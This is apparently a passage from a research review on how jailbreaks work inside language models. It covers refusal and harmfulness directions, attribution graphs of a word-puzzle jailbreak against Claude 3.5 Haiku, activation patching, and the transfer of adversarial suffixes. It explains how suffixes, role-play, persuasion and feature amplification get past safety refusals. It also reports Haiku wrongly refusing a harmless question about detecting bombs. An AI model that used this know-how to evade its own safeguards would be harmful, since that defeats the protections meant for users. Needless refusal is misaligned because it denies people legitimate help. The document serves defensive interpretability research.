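
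In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for a harmfulness signal in Vicuna-13B. They paired 64 harmful requests from AdvBench with 64 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. They then subtracted one activation vector from the other in each pair and used principal component analysis to find the main direction of these differences. This direction separated new harmful requests from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy.

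They then added one of two jailbreaks to the requests. An instruction to open with an affirmative phrase got past Vicuna's refusals about half the time, and a GCG suffix did so in most cases. The accuracy stayed above 90% with both. They concluded that the model's compliance must have some cause other than perceiving the request as harmless.

A probe can still identify harmful requests almost perfectly after a suffix has weakened the harmfulness signal too much to trigger refusal. Suppose harmful requests normally score 6 along the direction the probe reads and harmless ones score 1, and a suffix lowers the harmful score to 3. A probe with its threshold at 2 still classifies every request correctly. But if later layers produce a refusal only when the score exceeds 4, the model no longer refuses.

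The same paper reports an intervention on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. The suffix cut Vicuna's refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 16%. Adding the harmfulness vector to the activations brought the rate back to 81%, and the model still followed 92% of the harmless instructions. If the suffix had erased the difference between harmful and harmless requests, adding the same vector to both should have affected them equally. Some difference must therefore have survived and still influenced the answer, though it may have been partly a difference in topic, as with the refusal direction.

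### Vectors for types of jailbreak

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, came to a different conclusion by comparing many types of jailbreak. For each type, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change that the jailbreak makes to the activations:

v = mean over requests of (x with the jailbreak − x without it)

The same requests appear on both sides, so their subject matter largely cancels out. The jailbreak's own length and style don't cancel.

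They then subtracted the vector for one type of jailbreak from the model's activations while it answered prompts of another type, which made the second type less effective. In the version published two years later, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026; Panickssery was previously Rimsky) stress that this worked even between types with quite different meanings. They suggest that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism.

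Subtracting one jailbreak's vector can counter another jailbreak even when the two aren't very similar. In an invented example, role-play shifts the activation by (−3, 2) and a suffix shifts it by (−3, −1), where the first number is the component that affects refusal. Subtracting the role-play vector from the suffix's shift leaves (0, −3). The refusal component is back to normal, but the activation as a whole is still far from where it started. A vector that works across jailbreak types therefore shows that the types share something, but it doesn't identify what they share.

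Ball and colleagues tested one possible mechanism, the suppression of harmfulness, by measuring how closely activations matched a direction for harm. They report that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduced the model's perception of harm, which seems to contradict *Representation Engineering*. Both this reduction and the vectors' success across jailbreak types are consistent with a common mechanism. But the reduction accompanies successful attacks, and a model about to comply may differ in many ways from one about to refuse, regardless of how it represents harm.

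### Separating harm from refusal

On ordinary prompts, harm and refusal nearly always occur together, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests could represent either. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by comparing two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's message and the last template token. Arditi and colleagues, among others, had usually looked for refusal at the last template token.

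When Zhao and colleagues deleted the template tokens after the user's message, the refusal rate on AdvBench requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama-3-8B, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2-7B and from 100% to 85% in Llama-2-7B. This suggests that the models form much of the refusal while processing those tokens. But part of the drop could come from the unfamiliar format, since the models had learned to answer with the template in place.

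Next they used prompts on which harm and refusal disagree. Some were harmful requests that the models answered. Others were harmless requests that the models refused, such as a question about the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company. At each layer they computed:

s(x) = cos(x, centre of refused harmful requests) − cos(x, centre of accepted harmless requests)

A positive score means the activation lies closer to the harmful requests that the model refuses. At the last token of the user's message, harmful requests mostly scored positive even when the model answered them, and harmless ones mostly scored negative even when the model refused them. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, this reversal appeared only in later layers.

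The models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so Zhao and colleagues had to take many of the accepted harmful requests from another benchmark, Sorry-Bench. The mismatched prompts were therefore not a random sample, and the requests in Sorry-Bench may be harmful in less obvious ways. But they also checked the tokens between and just before these two positions, and both kinds of mismatched prompt clustered by harm in all three models only at the last token of the user's message.

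### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues also computed a steering direction at each of the two positions. The harmfulness direction came from harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the user's message, and the refusal direction came from refused and accepted requests at the last template token. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer made the model refuse 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse every time. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

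Either direction can cause a refusal, so we can't tell them apart by counting refusals. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which recognising harm leads to an affirmative answer. After each instruction, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the instruction could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model should answer "No" for a harmless instruction. If a direction represents harm, adding it should change the answer to "Certainly", but if it only pushes the model towards refusing, the answer should remain "No".

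Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly" on harmless instructions, and subtracting it changed "Certainly" to "No" on harmful ones. Adding the refusal direction on harmless instructions generally left the answer at "No". Subtracting it on harmful ones left the answer at "Certainly", so removing the push towards refusal didn't make the model judge them harmless. The pattern held across several wordings of the question, though the researchers had to adapt the wording to each model.

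The test shows more about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. A push towards refusal alone can't explain why adding the harmfulness direction produced "Certainly". But the refusal direction might increase both the recognition of harm and the tendency to say "No", which would work against each other in this task. The researchers also added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but had to add the refusal direction throughout the prompt, because adding it to the instruction alone did almost nothing. That fits the idea that refusal forms late in the prompt, but it makes the comparison less direct.

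Zhao and colleagues also cite Siu and colleagues, who compared refused harmful requests with refused harmless ones at the last token of the prompt. Because the model refuses both groups, the difference between them should contain little about refusal, and the resulting direction didn't reliably cause refusal.

### Which attacks hide the harm

Zhao and colleagues then applied both scores to three kinds of successful jailbreak: GCG suffixes, role-play templates with the request inserted, and persuasion, in which the attacker rewrites the request to make it sound legitimate. Suffixes and templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, but some of these prompts still scored as clearly harmful. Persuasion sometimes lowered the harmfulness score below zero, which means the model represented the prompt as harmless.

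They also built a detector from the harmfulness score. The table gives the percentage of successful jailbreaks that it still classified as harmful.

| Model | Adversarial suffixes | Persuasion | Role-play templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

In all three models, almost every successful suffix left the request on the harmful side. Persuasion hid the harm more often, which makes sense because it changes the request itself, whereas a suffix leaves the original wording in place. The outcome also depended on the model. Nearly half of the role-play prompts looked harmless in Qwen2, but none did in either Llama model.

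The suffix figures have the same weakness as the accuracy in *Representation Engineering*, because a prompt that barely crosses the threshold counts as much as one with a full-strength signal. The gibberish might also push the score towards harm, since the last token of the user's message is now the end of the suffix. Attaching the same suffixes to harmless requests would show whether it does.

The score also measures something narrower than harm in general. On an OpenAI moderation dataset, which is mostly passages rather than clear instructions, the Qwen2 version of the detector caught between 20% and 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. After Zhao and colleagues added a few examples from the relevant category, it caught at least 83%. Without such examples, the score seems to measure resemblance to the harmful instructions used to build it.

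### Which of these results conflict

Differences in token position explain much of the apparent conflict. Arditi and colleagues measured their suffix's effect at the last template token, which Zhao and colleagues found mainly encodes refusal. Zhao and colleagues group the jailbreak vectors of Ball and colleagues with this study, and argue that jailbroken and harmless prompts may look alike at that position because the model accepts both. If so, a suffix could suppress refusal at the template tokens while the end of the user's message still carries a signal of harm.

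This also fits the finding that suffixes dominate the information that attention brings to the template tokens. Whether the model has "recognised" the harm depends partly on how the word is defined, because the information about harm exists at one position but has too little effect at another, where the model needs it to begin a refusal.

Researchers still disagree about whether jailbreaks share a mechanism. Ball and colleagues propose that effective jailbreaks share one that reduces how harmful the model perceives a request to be. Zhao and colleagues find that attacks differ, with persuasion more likely than suffixes to hide the harm from the model. Deciding between these views would require measuring the same jailbreaks at both positions and applying the reply-inversion test to the jailbreak vectors. If subtracting a vector restored refusals but left the model's judgement of harm unchanged,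 the shared mechanism would be suppression of refusal rather than of perceived harm.

Zhao and colleagues note that the sparse-autoencoder study mentioned earlier also found signs of separate features for harmfulness and refusal, though the harmfulness features often responded to dangerous trigger words in the prompt. A model can detect the word "bomb" without assessing what the user wants to do with one, so these features may not represent a judgement that the request is harmful.

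### What safety training changes inside the model

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied where the division between safe and unsafe inputs comes from. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every input combines a task with something to perform it on. In English, "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" would be safe inputs, while "design a bomb" would be unsafe. Because safety depends on the combination, the models can't rely on a single forbidden word. During safety training, they learned to answer every unsafe input with the same special token, representing a refusal.

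Jain and colleagues found that safety training separated the activations for safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters, especially in the deeper layers. Direct preference optimisation and unlearning, which also train against unwanted answers, separated the clusters more widely than supervised fine-tuning did. The clusters also appeared in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which the researchers tested on 500 safe and unsafe instructions in English.

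To find the cause, they examined how training had changed the weights of the MLP layers. If W is a weight matrix before safety training and ΔW is the change, the new layer computes Wa + ΔWa for an input activation a. The change can be split into components, each with a strength σ, an input direction v and an output direction u:

ΔWa = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ (vᵢ·a)

Each component multiplies the amount of the input that lies along v by σ and adds the result to the output along u. In an invented example with one component, σ is 2 and v is (0, 1). An unsafe input of (0.6, 0.8) produces an extra output of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 along u, and a safe input of (1, 0) produces none.

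Jain and colleagues found that unsafe inputs activated the weight change, ΔW, much more than safe ones did, and that its output directions were nearly perpendicular to anything the original weights could produce. Later layers can therefore distinguish the extra output from everything else and use it as a marker. To test this, they scaled the change by a factor α, giving weights of W + αΔW. As α increased, the clusters moved further apart while behaviour on safe inputs stayed much the same. For supervised fine-tuning, values of α above 1 made the model more resistant to jailbreaks.

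They then attacked these models in ways modelled on the two failure modes from *Jailbroken*. For competing objectives, they combined safe and unsafe elements in one input. For mismatched generalisation, they used task tokens that safety training had left out but that meant the same as tokens it had covered. In another attack, they appended vectors that they optimised directly. This resembled GCG but was less constrained, because the vectors didn't have to correspond to real tokens.

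Success rates varied widely even within one failure mode. Against one model trained with direct preference optimisation, an input that mixed safe and unsafe text succeeded 97.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for one that paired a safe task with an unsafe task. Successful attacks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, and the stronger the attack, the closer they were. The change ΔW had almost no effect on these activations. In the invented example, a jailbreak that moved the input to (0.98, 0.2) would reduce the extra output from 1.6 to 0.4.

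Jain and colleagues conclude that the model processes a successful jailbreak as if it were safe. This supports the view that attacks hide the harm, but their artificial language can't really distinguish an attack that hides harm from one that blocks refusal. Only safety training makes an input "unsafe", and the correct response to every unsafe input is the same refusal token. Nothing in training therefore required the small models to represent harm separately from refusal, whereas Arditi and colleagues found that real base models already separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The researchers also measured the effect of ΔW at the token that predicts the first word of the output, where a real model's activations mainly reflect refusal.

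Fine-tuning a real model towards compliance gives more direct evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests they hadn't seen, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. The refusal direction also survived, though slightly weaker, since a direction computed after this training still made models refuse harmless requests. So a small amount of training can change how a model responds to harmful requests while barely changing how it represents them. Full safety training uses far more data, so it may still change the representation of harm.

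If a jailbroken model can recognise harm without refusing, one possible remedy is to link the two during training. *HARC* (2026) takes this approach, as indicated by its subtitle, "Coupling Harmfulness and Refusal Directions for Robust Safety Alignment".

### How many directions there are

Harm seems to have several partly related representations, while the representations of refusal for different kinds of request are much more alike. Zhao and colleagues extracted harmfulness and refusal directions from Qwen2 for several categories of harm. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. They then tried to make the model judge requests from this category harmless by subtracting different harmfulness directions. Subtracting the category's own direction or the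 one for adult content worked every time. Subtracting the one for political campaigning worked only 32% of the time, and subtracting the average direction over all categories worked 52% of the time.

Refusal also has a simple structure in some other measurements. Jain and colleagues report that after safety training, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the total spread of activations on unsafe inputs, measured by singular values, compared with 12% on safe inputs. But their small models gave the same one-token refusal to every unsafe input, which makes a single dominant direction more likely.

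To look for more than one refusal direction, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* used an optimisation procedure instead of subtracting averages. It searched for vectors that control refusal, and then for whole regions made up of such vectors. It calls these regions concept cones. A cone consists of all the combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

where the basis vectors b are perpendicular to one another. With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The paper drew 256 vectors from each cone, ablated them and measured how often the model then complied with harmful requests. It found cones of up to five dimensions that control refusal in all the models it tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

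Ablating one direction can prevent refusal even when a whole cone of directions controls it and the others are left in place, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model refuses whenever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 4, harmful requests lie at (3, 3) and harmless ones at (0, 0). Setting either coordinate of a harmful request to zero leaves a sum of 3, and removing the diagonal direction leaves 0, so each ablation prevents refusal. Adding 5 along any of these three directions to a harmless request makes the model refuse it. The same holds for every direction in the quarter-plane where neither coordinate is negative, even though refusal depends on only one sum.

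A cone therefore doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because its directions may not work independently. Even when two directions are perpendicular, ablating one in an early layer can change what later layers write along the other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* calls directions representationally independent if they pass a stricter test that accounts for such indirect effects, and it reports finding refusal directions that pass. These directions are stronger evidence for multiple mechanisms than the number of dimensions in a cone.

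The search selected vectors by their effect on refusal, so it may have found harmfulness directions as well as refusal directions. Zhao and colleagues showed that adding a harmfulness direction can also make a model refuse. Some vectors in a cone might therefore change the model's assessment of the request, while others change only its response. The reply-inversion test could distinguish the two kinds.

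*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) goes further and questions whether directions can describe jailbreaks at all. It trained probes to predict from a prompt's activations, before the model had written anything, whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes were highly accurate. Nonlinear probes, which can draw curved boundaries, transferred better than linear ones to nearby and deeper layers, and intervening in the model with the two kinds had substantially different effects. A curved boundary helps when no single threshold on a feature separates success from failure. For example, an attack might work when it shifts the feature moderately, but fail if the shift is too small and produce nonsense if it is too large.

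The paper concludes that successful jailbreaks rely on features specific to each attack type and model, not on a shared signature. This conflicts with the common mechanism that Ball and colleagues proposed, but the experimental results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions. A probe trained on one type of attack uses whatever best predicts success for that type, even if a weaker shared signal is also present. Subtracting a jailbreak vector can work through that shared signal even if the attack also changes other things. The vectors' success across attack types is therefore good evidence that jailbreaks overlap, but the probe results suggest that the overlap is too small to reliably predict which jailbreaks will work.

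## Tracing single jailbreaks step by step inside the model

An average over many jailbreaks may not describe any one of them. Suppose one jailbreak lowers only a model's harmfulness signal, by 4, and another lowers only its refusal signal, also by 4. The average is a drop of 2 in each signal, which neither jailbreak produced. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, raise this objection to accounts based on global directions. They add that a strategy that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about cyberattacks, so they look for why a particular jailbreak worked on a particular request.

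To trace a single jailbreak, researchers have split the model's activations into thousands or millions of smaller parts and followed a few of them through the layers. One or two directions are too coarse to show the individual steps.

### Sparse features and attribution graphs

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share them.

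A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, then rebuilds x from the list:

f = φ(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here φ is a nonlinear function, and W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d are learned. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but also pushes most entries of f to zero, so only a few are active on any token. Each entry is a feature with its own direction in the model's activation space. If one feature has a value of 2 and the direction (0.6, 0.8), and another has a value of 1 and the direction (1, 0), their contributions sum to (2.2, 1.6). If the true activation was (2.3, 1.5), the reconstruction error is (0.1, −0.1).

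Researchers label a feature with a concept only after it has been learned, by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and the label may be wrong.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the model but doesn't show what produced them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how activations were produced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which also uses sparse features but reproduces the MLP layers' computation instead of reconstructing an activation. Its 30 million features replaced the MLPs in a "replacement model" that people can partly interpret.

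The replacement doesn't match the original model exactly, so for each prompt Lindsey and colleagues added error nodes, which supply whatever the features miss and have no interpretation. They also copied the original model's attention weights and held them fixed. They could then calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. For example, a feature with a value of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a later feature contributes 1.5 to it. If a second feature contributes −0.4 and an error node 0.9, the later feature receives 2.0 in total, nearly half of it unexplained.

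An attribution graph is a map of these contributions, traced back from one word of the output. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to the answer, Austin. The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested it on the original. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

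### A hidden request in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method on a handwritten jailbreak prompt, not an optimised suffix. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in a small word puzzle and included a single request for both the solution and instructions. It only partly worked. Haiku wrote the word and one sentence of basic instructions, then declined to go into detail.

When someone asks Haiku directly how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for weapons. Together with "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for harmful requests and then refusal. In the puzzle version, the first step was missing. The graph for the first word of the answer showed separate paths that each raised the probability of some of the letters, but no feature for the whole word. Haiku therefore produced "bomb" without first representing the concept, so nothing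 could trigger a refusal. It also had about a 10% chance of garbling the end of the word, which is easier to explain if it was assembling letters.

Once Haiku had written the word, it could read what it had written, but it still didn't refuse. The two most relevant harm or refusal features reached only about 30% and 10% of the peak values they had reached on the direct request. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku now represented the topic but hadn't connected it with the request for instructions. The features for making a bomb became active only after Haiku had written "To make a bomb", and the graphs traced those words mainly to copying and grammar.

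The researchers tested this explanation by activating one of the "make a bomb" features earlier, when the word "bomb" first appeared. This activated the harmful-request features and could make Haiku refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the chance of an immediate refusal to at most 6%. The comparison supports the explanation, although the researchers had to set the "make a bomb" feature to ten times the value it later reached on its own.

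After Haiku wrote "To make a bomb", the features representing the request as dangerous were at roughly 80% of their strength on the direct request, but the chance that it would begin a refusal at that point was only about 5%. A couple of words later, about 30% of continuations still avoided specifics. Once Haiku had named a first ingredient, it nearly always continued to the end of the clause or sentence. In this case, the danger features became active too late to prevent the answer from starting, and the tendency to finish a sentence then delayed the refusal. The continuation heads that Deng and colleagues found in other models are a possible source of that tendency.

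The refusal finally came at the start of the next sentence, with the word "However". In the graph, features for harmful requests combined with features for new sentences to make that word likely. When the researchers changed the prompt so that the answer had no sentence breaks, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective, as this explanation predicts.

In another intervention, the researchers suppressed the new-sentence features while holding attention fixed. This mostly removed "However", and Haiku refused directly instead. When they let attention respond to the change, Haiku kept complying. The new sentence therefore seems to enable refusal mainly by changing what the model attends to, which the graph can't show because it was built with attention held fixed. The graph also can't explain why a feature stayed inactive, so the account of the missed refusal rests on comparing prompts and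 intervening in the model.

### A similar prompt with a different explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a second prompt, which they left out of their paper. It differed mainly in how it disguised the word "bomb", spelling it out letter by letter. Haiku refused. The researchers had expected this case to fall somewhere between the direct request and the successful jailbreak, but Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the graph showed a different route to refusal. Features for "bomb" activated the harmful-request features without any clear contribution from features for making a bomb.

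The researchers could test this without looking inside the model. If "make" played little part, Haiku should still refuse when "detect" replaced it. Haiku did refuse this harmless version, and its refusal wrongly implied that the user wanted to create explosives. It answered the same question about detection normally when the question used ordinary spelling or when the original word puzzle concealed the word. Spelling out the letters had therefore made Haiku more likely to refuse.

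The graph didn't explain why, because tracing back from the harmful-request features led mostly to error nodes. Haiku may have learned during training to refuse text that looked disguised, but the researchers found no direct evidence of this. Some feature labels were also misleading. A feature that seemed specific to making bombs also responded to usernames containing the word "bomb" and to a bomb emoji, which the original example texts had not revealed. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary.

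Two prompts with the same hidden word and nearly the same wording needed different explanations. Changing one word of the puzzle in the successful jailbreak also made Haiku likely to refuse before giving any instructions. The account of that jailbreak may therefore not apply to other prompts of its kind, let alone to an adversarial suffix. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only cases where the method worked.

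The researchers also looked for a more general pattern in refusals, using 200 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench. Several dozen features repeatedly influenced the decision to refuse and formed loose groups, which suggests a more complicated mechanism than one refusal direction. Features for particular dangers, such as software backdoors, fed into more general ones for harmful requests. The general features were active mostly in chats, so the researchers suggest that pretraining teaches the model about separate kinds of harm and fine-tuning connects them to refusal.

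### The fewest changes that restore refusal

Kumar and Ahuja start from a pair of prompts, a harmful request that the model refuses and a successful jailbreak of the same request. Their method, LOCA (short for "local, causal"), looks for a small set of changes that makes the jailbroken model refuse again. Each change is a form of activation patching that affects one feature at one token, leaving the rest of that token's vector as it was:

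h̃ = h_j − v(v·h_j) + v(v·h_o)

Here h_j is the activation in the jailbreak run, h_o is one from the refused request, and v is the unit vector in the feature's direction. The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA matches each jailbreak token to a token of the original request, repeating or skipping original tokens as needed.

Trying every combination of token and feature would take too long. LOCA instead uses a gradient to estimate how much each patch would reduce the difference between the two runs' predictions for the first answer token, measured as a KL divergence:

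predicted change = (gradient of the KL divergence · v) × ((h_o − h_j) · v)

LOCA estimates the change from each patch by multiplying the slope along the feature's direction by the distance the patch would move the activation. With a slope of −0.5 and a distance of 2, the estimated change is −1.0. With a slope of 0.8 and a distance of −0.5, it is −0.4, so LOCA would choose the first patch. It then runs the model with that patch in place and recalculates the estimates before choosing the next one.

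Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on successful attacks from a collection of 10,800 attempts made with 35 jailbreak methods. They allowed up to 20 patches, all in one layer, and repeated the search at different layers.

| Model | Where LOCA restored refusal | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Early layers | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | By layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 22 | 10 |
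| Gemma-3-27B | Layer 36 onwards | 9 |

In Llama, LOCA restored refusal in every tested case from layer 7. Two earlier methods generally failed even after 20 patches. Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt these methods, which were not designed to explain single jailbreaks. Both average the gradient over all tokens and choose every patch at the start. LOCA performed worse in Gemma-2-2B when it did the same, so its advantage seems to come from treating tokens separately and updating the estimates after each patch.

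In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly patched tokens in the user's message. By the middle layers, it more often patched template tokens and punctuation in the message. This suggests that information relevant to refusal starts on the words of the prompt and later collects on the tokens around and after them. Lindsey and colleagues noticed something similar in Haiku, where harmful-request features were often active on the line breaks just after the user's message.

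The user's message includes the jailbreak's wording, though, and many jailbreaks surround or rewrite the request. A suffix can't change the activations on the request tokens that precede it, so the early-layer result may differ for GCG suffixes.

Kumar and Ahuja examined one AutoDAN attack in detail, a role-play prompt that got Llama to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. Two patches at layer 11 were enough to undo the jailbreak. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests at a template token, and the other weakened a feature for requests to write code at a punctuation mark. They conclude that the attack suppressed a signal of harm and made the request resemble harmless programming.

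At layer 3, the explanation took five patches and made much less sense. One feature responded to text about newsletters and website cookies, and another to descriptions of chemical companies. The last patch restored refusal by strengthening a feature that normally responds to harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature. LOCA can therefore find a short list of effective changes without giving an understandable explanation.

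It also measures refusal by the first token alone. In about 10% of the successful jailbreaks of Llama, the harmful answer began with the same word as the refusal, so the first token couldn't distinguish them. As a check, Kumar and Ahuja generated full answers for 50 Llama jailbreaks after 20 patches. According to a HarmBench classifier, LOCA again prevented more harmful answers than the other methods.

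Pairing tokens at random worked as well as pairing them in order, which is a more serious problem for the explanations. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in the original request carry similar safety information. If so, a patch may work by bringing in that information from any token in the request, even if the jailbreak hadn't removed it from the token that receives the patch.

### Looking for the features that cause compliance

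Another approach is to find features that become active during a jailbreak and change them directly. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. They wrote 30 pairs of prompts, each with a harmless request and an attack, such as a role-play or a gradual change of subject. Four of the 30 attacks succeeded. For each of these, they switched off the three features whose activation had risen most compared with the harmless prompt, but this did not restore refusal in any of the four cases.

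They suggest that the attacks spread their effect over many features, so others can compensate when a few are missing. That is plausible, but the three features made up only about 15% of the new activity, and a feature can be very active without affecting the answer. LOCA chooses changes by their estimated effect on the output, which may be one reason it succeeded where this method failed.

Wagle and colleagues also compared the attribution graphs of the two prompts in each pair. Their main measure, path rerouting, is how much each of the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph changes under attack. A path's strength is the product of its connection strengths. If a path's two connections change from 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.1, its strength falls from 0.20 to 0.05, a relative change of 0.75.

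Path rerouting had a correlation of 0.461 with attack success (p = 0.010), while three simpler measures showed no significant relationship. The estimate is very uncertain because only four attacks succeeded, and its 95% confidence interval is 0.19 to 0.72. The graphs covered only the first six layers. When the researchers extended them to 16 layers, the correlation fell to 0.213 and was no longer significant. Path rerouting was zero for all 500 further pairs with unrelated topics because their graphs had no paths in common.

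They blame the weaker result at 16 layers on poor reconstruction, but the main analysis has the same problem. Their transcoder captured only 21% of the variance in layer 3 and 44% in layer 5, according to a table in the appendix, although the accompanying text gives over 98% for every layer. Error nodes make the replacement model's predictions almost identical to the original's, with an average KL divergence of 0.0014 in one test. Without them, the divergence was 46.96, so the close match depends on the error nodes' corrections and doesn't show that the features explain the computation.

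The graphs also connect features only at the same token, so they leave out information that attention moves between tokens. Each attack is paired with a harmless prompt, so the difference between the two graphs includes the change from a harmless subject to a harmful one. Kumar and Ahuja avoid this problem by pairing a refused request with a jailbreak of the same request.

Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, took the opposite approach, trying to cause harmful answers by strengthening features. They used the small model Gemma-2-2B and 265 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails. For each prompt, another language model picked out harmful phrases from an unsafe answer in the dataset. The researchers converted these phrases into directions and found the prompt tokens whose activations pointed the same way. They then collected the sparse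 features active on those tokens and grouped those that tended to be active together.

They compared three ways of forming the groups. Two used all the matching tokens, and one started from the single best-matching token. For each group, they amplified the top three features in one layer while the model answered. A language model scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The score rose in 17.4% of 10,306 trials, compared with 6.0% when they amplified the same features on harmless rewrites of the prompts. Answers that originally scored 1 rose to 5 in 3.7% of cases and to 4 in 1.1%. Starting from one token worked about as well as the better of the two methods that used all the matching tokens. The effects were strongest in layers 14 to 25 of the model's 26.

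The effect depends on the prompt, but it's less clear that these particular features represent harm. The comparison changes the prompt and keeps the features, so it can't show whether amplifying other features would have had as large an effect. Some labels also have no obvious connection with the prompt's subject. For one prompt about self-harm, the score rose from 1 to 5 when the researchers amplified features labelled as physical appearance, urban development, and betrayal between characters. In the larger Gemma-2-9B-IT, amplification affected few prompts, and it had more effect in the early and middle layers than in the late one.

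Das and colleagues distinguish Gemma-2-2B from its instruction-tuned version, so the model they steered may have been the base model, which has had no safety training. If so, their experiment would show how to make harmful text more likely, but not how a jailbreak overcomes refusal, even though they describe their results as breaking the model's alignment.

### What a restored refusal proves

An intervention that reliably restores refusal may not reverse the change that caused the jailbreak. Suppose a model refuses when two features add up to more than 4. On a request without the jailbreak, their values are 5 and 1. The jailbreak lowers the first to 1, so the sum falls to 2 and the model no longer refuses. Raising the second feature from 1 to 4 restores refusal, even though the jailbreak didn't change that feature.

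LOCA partly avoids this because it can only copy values from the refused request, so it can't change a feature that has the same value in both runs. But two prompts with different wording differ in many features, some of which may be unrelated to why the jailbreak worked. A stronger test would also copy the same few features from the jailbreak into the refused request to see whether the model then complies. If it did, changing those features would be enough to cause the failure as well as to repair it.

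None of these studies traced an ordinary GCG suffix. Lindsey and colleagues and Wagle and colleagues used handwritten prompts, and Kumar and Ahuja pooled many kinds of attack without reporting a separate result for GCG. Das and colleagues ran an adapted version of GCG for comparison, optimising three-token suffixes to change sparse features in layer 16 rather than to produce an affirmative opening. These suffixes led to 26 answers with the highest harmfulness score. Feature amplification led to 17, but they could apply it to fewer prompts.

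Attribution graphs in their current form may be poorly suited to GCG suffixes. In Ben-Tov and colleagues' experiments, a suffix acted mainly by changing what reached the template tokens through attention. Lindsey and colleagues hold attention fixed in their graphs, and Wagle and colleagues leave out all connections between tokens. LOCA doesn't have this limitation because it patches the residual stream after attention has acted. It could show which features a suffix changes at the template tokens, but not which attention heads changed them.

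## Why a suffix made for one request works on others

When GCG optimises a suffix for one request, its loss doesn't reward success on any other. Some of these suffixes still work on requests about quite different subjects. Arditi and colleagues found only one such suffix that worked widely among their 100, too few to show what these suffixes have in common. A proper comparison needs many suffixes, including ones that fail.

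*Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison. It is the revised version of the 2025 study that linked successful suffixes to the refusal direction. It uses 100 suffixes for each of 100 JailbreakBench requests. Pairing each suffix with the other 99 requests gives 100 × 100 × 99 = 990,000 pairs for each of the four models.

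Llama-3-70B judged the answers. A research assistant checked 2,000 of its verdicts and agreed with 98.65% of them, though that rate may be inflated if the assistant could see the verdicts while checking.

### Easy requests and potent suffixes

Ball and colleagues drew the results as a grid, with a row for each request, a column for each suffix and a coloured cell for each success. Some rows were much fuller than others, so certain requests were vulnerable to many suffixes. In the 2023 results on GPT-4, too, different suffixes tended to succeed on the same requests. Some columns were also fuller, so certain suffixes worked on many requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

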